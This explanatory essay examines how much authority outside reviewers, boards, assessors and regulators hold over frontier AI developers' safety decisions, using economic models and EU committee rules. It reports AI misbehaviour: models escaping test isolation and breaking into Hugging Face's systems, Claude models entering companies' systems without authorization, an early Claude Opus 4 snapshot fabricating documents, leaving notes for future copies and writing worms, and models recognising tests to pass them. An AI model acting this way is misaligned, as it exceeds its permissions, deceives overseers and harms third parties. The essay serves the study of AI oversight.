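# Degrees of outside authority over AI developers' safety decisions, from consultation to veto

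## The decisions at stake and who counts as an outsider

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each decides for itself whether a new model has become dangerous, whether its protections are good enough, and whether to release it. Outsiders can influence these decisions to different degrees. The weakest form of influence is advice, which the developer may ignore. A developer may also have to notify outsiders of what it is doing, respond publicly to their findings, or get their approval in certain cases. The strongest form is a veto. How much any of these arrangements constrains a developer depends on which decisions the outsider can influence and how independent the outsider is of the people who run the company.

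A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the model capabilities the company considers dangerous and the steps it will take when they appear. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The dangers it lists include help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of AI research itself. These frameworks began as voluntary, but law now covers some of the same subjects. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

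The question of outside authority became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems without authorization, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Anthropic then pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and unreleased models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors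 on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

### Six decisions

A safety framework involves at least six decisions, and authority over one gives an outsider no control over the others. Public debate tends to focus on one of them, the release of a model.

Someone has to decide how a threshold is worded, and the wording can determine whether a model crosses it. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold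 gain, then a doubled year would bring something like an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if the company estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A reviewer who may only check models against the definition has to accept that choice.

Judging whether a particular model has crossed the line, the threshold call, is a separate matter and rarely mechanical. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. In February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold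 then in force, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out confidently was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a call depends this much on judgment, a competent outsider could look at the same evidence and honestly disagree.

If a model is over the risk threshold, the developer must judge whether its safeguards suffice. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff might argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, or that monitoring will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale. They also weigh the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it does so openly, adds no meaningful overall risk and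 stays more protective than the rival. An outside judge of OpenAI's safeguards would therefore need to know a good deal about its competitors.

The next decision is whether to deploy a model, either to the public or inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats these as successive stages after research, with a safety review before a model moves to each one. A veto over public release alone would not cover internal use, where a model can speed up the development of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Some critics think developers have left internal use too loosely constrained. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

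Whether to continue training is an even earlier decision. The models that reached Hugging Face were under test, so a check at release would have come too late. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network isolation on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic has postponed its next pre-training run, the first large stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Both companies made these decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That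 would at least give an outsider something to examine while the run could still be stopped.

The last decision is whether to amend the framework, which affects all the others. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Before the February 2026 rewrite, the company had committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework.

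### Who decides now

Suppose Anthropic wants to let a new model carry out large-scale research inside the company without a human steering each step. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member designated to carry out the policy, decides whether to approve this. If the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It then includes the model in its next Risk Report, which it issues every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them.

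In-house experts draft that report. Colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for their views. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section for Claude's own review of the risk assessment. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. After approving the report, they share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent interests wider than its investors'. The Board and the Trust must also approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway.

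Ordinarily, the directors and the Trust learn of a decision after two people have already made it, and by then the model may have been in use for months. The next Risk Report must cover whether such internal deployments still appear reasonable, which is useful for learning but does not stop them.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal appointees reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and may decide without it; OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them, which gives the directors a firmer role than Anthropic's have under its policy. It is harder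 to tell how closely OpenAI follows its 2025 text in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also keeps the decision in-house. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a Google corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

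### Degrees of distance

An outside party is a person or body that does not answer to the developer's management. Few candidates fit this definition perfectly. The hardest to classify are attached bodies, which are part of the developer's legal structure but are supposed to be independent of its executives.

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, the Trust had five trustees, chosen by Anthropic's board: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Matheny and Christiano left within the first year, and later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Under the 2023 terms, trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors, so they can drop a colleague by not renewing the term. The announcement described no procedure for removing a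 trustee sooner. The Trust also holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority.

The Trust is arguably an outsider because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and management does not pick them. But the company designed the Trust, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust also depends on the company for much of its information, and gained the right to regular briefings only in April 2026, with version 3.2 of the policy. The Board can amend that policy after only consulting the Trust, although the Trust elects directors to the Board. The 2023 terms also predate Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which brought in new stockholders.

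OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began even closer to management. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman led the committee when the company formed it in May 2024, alongside the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. By September OpenAI had recast it as an independent oversight committee with authority to delay releases. Peters reported in The Verge that the computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired it, and that the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had headed the National Security Agency. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The full board appoints the committee's members and can replace them, as is normal for a board committee.

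The committee looks more like a strong form of ordinary board oversight than an outside party. Those four members are directors of the organisation whose decisions they review, and Altman kept his seat on the Foundation's board when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The committee also hears about safety evaluations from company leadership. The main argument for treating it as outside is that none of the four worked for OpenAI. We can infer little about the committee's power from whether it counts as outside.

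Commercial partners are entirely outside the developer's structure. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, while Amazon and Google both host Anthropic's models and have invested in the company. A partner of this size could in principle refuse to carry a model it thought unsafe. But it also earns money when the model is released, and Anthropic bars any organisation with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. Under the same policy, Anthropic's own officer checks major partnership contracts for consistency with the safety rules, so the developer scrutinises the partner.

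Assessors paid by a developer are outside its chain of command, but they may hesitate to offend a client. Anthropic addresses this in its selection rules. A reviewer should not be a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The individual reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, must not have family ties, romantic relationships or shared living arrangements with Anthropic staff. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval.

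Assessors with their own funding are further removed from the developer. The four organisations now working with OpenAI are METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations that tests what AI systems can do unaided. Goodfire is a venture-backed company that analyses the inner workings of models, and the "primary audience" for its work at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even a fully self-funded assessor sees only what the developer agrees to show. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

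Public authorities are the most distant outsiders. They include regulators, prosecutors and government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer does not choose them or pay their fees, and some can compel it to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he counts as 80 incidents of lost control, including the Hugging Face breach. Government testers often have no power to compel a developer and work by agreement with it, so they have much the same access problem as private assessors. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether every relevant frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate. It would accept national regulation as one form of this, and suggests that auditors and standards bodies might do the job on a voluntary basis in the meantime.

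## Five forms of authority and how to tell them apart

Two outsiders who are equally independent of a developer can have very different powers over it. Suppose a reviewer tests a new model and concludes it is too dangerous to release, but the developer disagrees. What happens next depends on which of five forms of authority the reviewer has.

- Advice is an outside view that the developer may ignore without giving reasons.
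- Notification is a duty or promise to tell an outsider about a decision or fact without needing the outsider's agreement, sometimes with a waiting period during which the developer may not proceed.
- A comply-or-explain review produces recommendations that the developer must either follow or publicly give reasons for rejecting.
- Conditional sign-off is outside approval that the developer needs only in stated cases, or that the outsider must give once the developer has met stated conditions.
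- A binding veto is a power to stop a decision on the outsider's own judgment, which the developer cannot override.

An arrangement's name is a poor guide to its form. An "oversight board" may only be able to advise, and an "approval process" may let the company go ahead if nobody replies. Six questions distinguish the forms more reliably.

### Six questions

The most important difference is who prevails when the developer and the outside body disagree. When they agree, all five forms look the same, so a developer that has followed its advisers for years may seem to be under a veto. The developer makes the final decision under advice, notification and comply-or-explain review, although comply-or-explain review requires it to defend its choice in public.

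The default rule settles what happens if the outsider says nothing or runs out of time. Suppose a reviewer has 30 days to use a veto. If silence counts as consent, the developer gains by answering the reviewer's requests slowly, and an understaffed reviewer will let through models it never finished testing. If silence counts as refusal, the developer has a strong incentive to hand over evidence quickly, but the reviewer can block a model by doing nothing and never has to defend that choice.

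It also matters whether the outsider acts before or after the decision. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and a later ruling can't undo the release. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, though customers may depend on it by then.

If a developer needs outside approval only for models above a danger threshold, whoever decides whether a model crosses that threshold controls whether the reviewer has any say. At Anthropic, for example, company staff draft the argument that determines whether the Board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report. A mechanical trigger, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model, would take this discretion away from the developer, but it would track danger less closely.

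A reviewer who must base a refusal on stated criteria has less power than one who may refuse for any reason, because the developer can contest the refusal or meet the criteria. But criteria can miss dangers that nobody foresaw when writing them. Some sign-offs are required only in stated cases, but the outsider may withhold them for any reason. These work like a narrow veto.

Last, someone must be able to enforce the result. A company that breaks its own published policy mainly risks embarrassment, while a contract gives the other party a claim in court and a statute may let a regulator impose penalties. The form of authority does not determine whether it can be enforced, so a legal right to notification could constrain a company more than a veto it has only promised in a blog post.

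The table gives the usual answers, though particular arrangements can depart from them.

| | Advice | Notification | Comply-or-explain review | Conditional sign-off | Binding veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prevails in a disagreement? | Developer | Developer, after any waiting period | Developer, if it publishes its reasons | Outsider, in the stated cases or until the developer meets the conditions | Outsider |
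| What if the outsider is silent? | Developer proceeds | Developer proceeds, after any waiting period | Developer proceeds | Depends on the default rule | Depends on the default rule |
| Does the outsider act before or after the decision? | Either | Either, but before if there is a waiting period | Either | Before | Usually before |
| Who decides that the role is triggered? | Usually the developer | The developer, which knows the facts first | The developer or a fixed schedule | Often the developer, through its threshold call | The developer, a fixed rule or the outsider |
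| Must a refusal rest on stated criteria? | The outsider cannot refuse | The outsider cannot refuse | The outsider cannot refuse | Yes, if approval is due once conditions are met | No |
| Who can enforce the result? | Nobody | A regulator or court, if the duty is legal | A regulator or court, but only over the duty to respond | A court or regulator, which may also rule on whether the developer met the conditions | A court or regulator, or whoever physically controls the release |

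Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) offers a similar ranking, with eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Her main point, that officials can consult people at length without giving them any power, still holds. But a single scale has no place for a veto that lapses if the reviewer doesn't respond within 30 days, which may constrain a developer less than a well-publicised comply-or-explain review. Arnstein generally treated higher rungs as better because she was writing about residents who lacked power over decisions that affected their own lives. More power for an expert reviewer, though, makes the outcome worse when the reviewer is wrong about a model.

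### How silence works in the European Union

European Union law shows how much the default rule can matter, because it gives the same kind of committee different powers under different procedures. EU laws often leave details to the European Commission, the Union's executive, which settles them in "implementing acts", such as one allowing a genetically modified maize onto the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) requires the Commission to take the draft first to a committee of representatives from the member states. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote.

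Under the advisory procedure, the committee gives its opinion, by simple majority if it votes. The Commission then decides, "taking the utmost account" of the opinion and the discussion, but it can go ahead even if every state objects.

Under the examination procedure, the committee votes by qualified majority, which takes roughly 55% of the states with 65% of the Union's population. The Commission must adopt a draft that such a majority supports and may not adopt one that such a majority opposes. The law that gives the Commission its power also determines which procedure applies. Examination is the norm for subjects such as tax, trade, and health and safety. According to the European Parliament's summary of a 2016 review, only about 10% of committee opinions came under the advisory procedure.

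Often neither side reaches a qualified majority, an outcome officially called "no opinion". The Commission may then ordinarily adopt the act, unless it concerns certain sensitive fields, including taxation, financial services and the protection of health, or more than half of the committee's members oppose it. The underlying law can also provide that no opinion blocks the act. Under the *Committee procedure* article of the EU's directive on scrap vehicles, for example, the Commission "shall not adopt" the draft if the committee delivers no opinion.

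The Commission can get around such a block by amending the draft and returning to the same committee, or by taking the original to an appeal committee, which also votes by qualified majority. If the appeal committee delivers no opinion, the Commission is generally free to adopt the act, even though the same result in the first committee blocks a food safety measure.

A different rule applies when a single member state is silent. If the committee votes in writing, a member that neither opposes the draft nor explicitly abstains before the deadline is counted as agreeing to it.

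In practice, the default rule has decided the hard cases. The European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) counts 2,039 opinions that year, of which 31 were "no opinion" and only one was negative. The negative vote concerned the labelling of two food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew the draft. The appeal committee reached no opinion on any of the 22 drafts it considered, and the Commission adopted them all. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows the same pattern for 2024, when the appeal committee reached no opinion 11 times and the Commission adopted 11 acts. It also lists ten drafts on genetically modified food and feed that the Commission adopted after neither committee reached an opinion.

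The single negative vote does not prove that the committees are powerless, because the prospect of such a vote may be enough to change an act. The chair has to look for widely supported solutions and can amend a draft until the committee gives its opinion. The appeal cases are stronger evidence that the committees have little power, since member states had failed to agree twice and the default rule produced the same result each time. The Commission itself considers this outcome particularly problematic on sensitive subjects, where it may be legally obliged to decide on an authorisation although the states have reached no majority either way. It proposed changes in 2017, but Parliament and the Council were still far apart on them in 2023.

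The same regulation also shows that an outside body has less control when it reviews a decision after it takes effect. In urgent cases, a law may let the Commission adopt an act at once, normally for up to six months, and consult the committee within 14 days. If the examination procedure applies and the committee votes against the act, the Commission must repeal it immediately, but repeal cannot undo what happened in the meantime.

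### Formal and real authority

A reviewer with a clear right to refuse can still have little influence if it cannot judge the evidence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal, such as a board of directors, oversees an agent, such as a manager, who proposes projects. Both can work to learn how the possible projects would turn out, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

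Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The agent gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal understands a proposal and e is the probability that the agent does. If a reviewer understands one proposal in five and the developer understands nine in ten, the developer's choice goes through 72% of the time, even though the reviewer has the right to overrule every proposal. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent deadlines shift real authority further towards the agent. They remark that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can follow a model through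 its development and know more when a decision is due.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is always at least somewhat good for the principal. That may be false for a dangerous AI model, and an uninformed reviewer might do better to refuse everything. In a footnote, they discuss a related case in which one project would harm the principal and the agent can prove facts about it. The principal can then withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules that project out. A reviewer with the power to refuse could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an adviser could only ask for the evidence.

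However, people may share less information with someone who has the right to overrule them. In the model, when interests differ enough, a subordinate withholds facts that would help his superior investigate, because she might use what she learns to overrule him. An independent agent, whom she cannot overrule, tells her more. By this logic, a developer might speak more openly to an adviser than to a veto holder, which is a serious argument for the weaker forms of authority, at least where the outsider has no independent right of access to staff and test results.

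Aghion and Tirole also compare prior approval with a right to step in later at a cost. A principal who bears the cost of a reversal will use the right only when the stakes are high. If recalling a model costs society 50, a sensible reviewer won't recall one that does net harm of 20, though they would have blocked its release beforehand.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Releasing a new model earns its developer 100. If the model is dangerous, it does harm of 1,000, of which the developer bears 200 through lawsuits and lost business. A reviewer finds a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer accepts this figure. A fix would cost 60 and cut the chance to 3%. Society's payoff includes the developer's earnings, the cost of any fix and all of the harm, but for simplicity leaves out any benefit to users.

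| Choice | Developer's payoff | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 − 30% of 200 = 40 | 100 − 30% of 1,000 = −200 |
| Fix, then release | 100 − 60 − 3% of 200 = 34 | 100 − 60 − 3% of 1,000 = 10 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Advice doesn't change the release, because the developer believes the reviewer but still prefers a payoff of 40 to one of 34. Notification doesn't change it either, unless the person notified has some other power to use during a waiting period. The conflict arises because the developer bears only a fifth of the harm. The fix benefits society whenever the risk is above 9%, but it benefits the developer only when the risk is above 33%.

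This gap gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate. If the reviewer had reported 45% and the developer had believed it, the developer would have chosen the fix. Developers can work this out and will discount what they hear. Sobel and Crawford (1982) analyse this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a model in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose interests differ. They show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. Under some further assumptions, the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

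For example, suppose the reviewer wants whatever is best for society and can only find a risk of 1%, 30% or 45%. The reviewer would want the developer to make the fix at both 30% and 45%, and so would report 45% in either case. The developer then learns only that the risk is one of the two higher figures. If those two findings are equally common, the risk averages 37.5% and the developer makes the fix. If findings of 30% are five times as common as findings of 45%, the average is 32.5% and the developer always releases the model without the fix, even when the risk is 45%. It would have made the fix at 45% if it could have trusted the report.

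The problem is smaller when the developer can check the evidence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of unverifiable advice with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The developer does not need to trust a reviewer who hands over tests it can rerun. Such tests would deal with disbelief but not with the conflict of interest, since in the original example the developer believes the 30% figure and releases the model anyway.

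Under a comply-or-explain review, the developer can still release if it publicly rejects the finding. It might lose customers or staff by doing so, or attract the attention of regulators. If this loss is more than 6, releasing without the fix is worth less than 34 to the developer, so it makes the fix. If no fix exists, the developer's only alternative is to hold the model and earn nothing, so only a loss of more than 40 stops the release. This form of review is therefore much better at getting a developer to make affordable improvements than to give up a product.

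If sign-off is conditional on the fix, the developer can't release the model as it is. It prefers 34 to nothing, so it makes the fix, and society gets 10. A flat veto stops the release and leaves everyone with 0, which is far better for society than −200 but worse than the fix.

A developer can usually return with a revised proposal after a veto, and what the veto holder will accept depends on what would happen after another refusal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept it or reject it, in which case spending reverts to a level set by law. Officials who want to spend as much as possible will propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to this fallback, so they gain more from controlling the proposal when the fallback is worse for voters.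 Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection would leave a budget of 30, officials can get 70 approved. If it would leave nothing, they can get 100.

A developer has the same advantage over a reviewer who can only say yes or no. Suppose a cheaper fix costs 55 and leaves a 4% risk, which gives the developer 37 and society 5. The reviewer should accept it if rejecting it would give society 0, although the full fix would give society 10. Now suppose that holding the model back would send its customers to a careless rival, causing society a loss of 50. The reviewer should then accept even a fix that costs 42 and leaves a 10% risk, because society would get −42 instead of −50. The developer would get 38.

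A sign-off rule that required a risk of at most 3% would exclude both of these offers, and the developer would make the full fix. Stated criteria limit the reviewer's discretion, but here they also stop the developer from controlling the reviewer's options. Romer and Rosenthal model a single vote, though, and a veto holder who deals with the same developer year after year might get the full fix without such a rule, by building a reputation for refusing anything less.

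So far the reviewer has been right about the risk. Suppose instead that a veto holder estimates the risk at 30% when it is actually 1%, and blocks the model. Release would have been worth 98 to the developer and 90 to society, but both get nothing. Making sign-off conditional on the fix would do less damage, but the developer would still spend 60 to prevent at most 10 of expected harm.

Comply-or-explain review handles this mistake best if the developer knows the true risk. If that risk is 1%, the fix would leave the developer with at most 40, so it will reject the finding and release the model unless the public cost exceeds 58. With a public cost between 6 and 58, the developer will therefore make the fix when the risk is 30% and release the model when it is 1%. But a developer that wrongly believes the risk is 1% will also reject the finding, and society then gets −200. The case for giving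 the developer the final decision therefore depends on the developer judging the risk better than the reviewer does.

A veto can be worth having even if the veto holder is often wrong. Compared with release, blocking a model with a 30% risk leaves society better off by 200 on average, while blocking one with a 1% risk leaves it worse off by 90. If every blocked model carries one of these two risks, the veto does more good than harm as long as more than about 31% of them carry the higher one. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If a dangerous model did harm of 10,000 rather than 1,000, blocking a model with a 1% risk would leave society no worse off on average.

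## Advice: outside findings the developer may ignore

Most outside testing of frontier models ends in advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model's safety or add evidence for them. OpenAI still makes the claims and decides how to act on them.

A private warning informs only the developer. If the adviser publishes it, customers, journalists and regulators learn of the problem too, and the developer can no longer claim that nobody raised it. Bad publicity can discourage a release, much as it does under a comply-or-explain review, but the developer doesn't have to respond to the advice.

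Advice on unreleased models nearly always comes at the developer's request, because only the developer can provide access. This lets the developer choose the questions and the timetable. Outsiders who act uninvited, for example by testing a model already on sale, choose their own questions but can't see internal records. Some arrangements fall in between, such as METR's with OpenAI, in which METR will set its own priorities but only within a single training run.

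### A warning about Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, an early version of Claude Opus 4 saved partway through its development. Apollo tested it in contrived situations where deception would help it reach a goal. The model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. These attempts would probably have failed in practice, but Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, publicly or inside the company.

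Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version in May 2025. It published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. In the card, Anthropic attributed the results largely to the snapshot's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since mostly corrected. Nobody repeated Apollo's exact tests on the released version. Anthropic concluded from its own experience with similar tests that this version would not have problems nearly as severe.

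Apollo had objected to a version that Anthropic never put on sale, so it would be unfair to call this a release against outside advice. But Apollo had no right to check the corrected model. Under a conditional sign-off, Anthropic would have needed Apollo's approval of that model before releasing it.

Testing both early and late versions is one way to close this gap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers' safety practices, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Apollo Research also compared GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, with earlier checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, which means covertly working against the developer in pursuit of unintended goals. We can learn little about Apollo's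 influence from a reassuring result like this, because OpenAI had no reason to resist it.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release, by agreement with the developers. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed both, alongside private evaluators, as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". That leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant, although either institute might also publish its own results.

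Developers seem to follow this kind of advice readily when it concerns a specific flaw. In 2025 CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. It could confirm the weaknesses itself and fix them without giving up the product. Apollo's warning about Claude was harder to act on, because Apollo and Anthropic could disagree about what behaviour in a contrived scenario implied for ordinary use.

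Developers may also take a government tester's findings more seriously than a private one's, since the government can pass laws and award contracts. Some proposals would make CAISI testing mandatory, but the developer might still keep the final decision.

### Who approves the published version

Publication adds less pressure if the developer controls what the adviser can publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, a condition METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. In return, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and updated answers to a questionnaire for METR's pilot report on frontier risks.

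METR had more control over its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined whether the model could accelerate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This would matter most if the findings were bad, because a developer with the power to approve a report can ask for softer wording, or take so long that the model is already on sale when the report appears. If the developer can only suggest edits, it has to persuade the evaluator to accept them.

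The disclosure about OpenAI's approval helps readers judge how much to trust the post. But if a developer blocks a report, readers may never learn that anyone reviewed the model. A promise to announce every outside review before it begins would help, because people would then notice if a report never appeared.

Even an evaluator's public disagreement may not affect any decision. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to some of the supporting arguments. These objections gave Anthropic no immediate reason to change course, though weak arguments could matter a great deal for a later, more capable model. Anthropic has since added outside review of some Risk Reports to its policy.

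Developers also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. In September 2026, OpenAI included this among seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The request is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, because people already using the model would benefit from knowing straight away.

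Evaluators may soften their own reports too. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of AI products. It has acknowledged that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator that annoys a developer could lose the access it needs to give useful advice.

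### Too little time, too late

Outside evaluators often work to very short deadlines. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

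A rushed evaluator is more likely to miss a danger, and the developer has a better excuse for dismissing what the evaluator does find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses them may get no access.

Even the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was brief. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents far less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt later complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing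 key details.

More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings where researchers obtain them. Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Mallen still sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing long-term goals beyond their immediate task. A developer that rejects a finding may therefore have good scientific reasons, but outsiders will struggle to tell them from excuses.

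Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of testing just before release, which is that some of the worst dangers may arise long before then, as with the Hugging Face attack. A misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from its developers' intentions, might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on how the company behaves, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't check that.

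### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for controlling the pace of AI development. The company promised them access comparable to an employee's so that they could watch training and examine how it builds and deploys its models. Altman made a matching pledge of "employee-like access".

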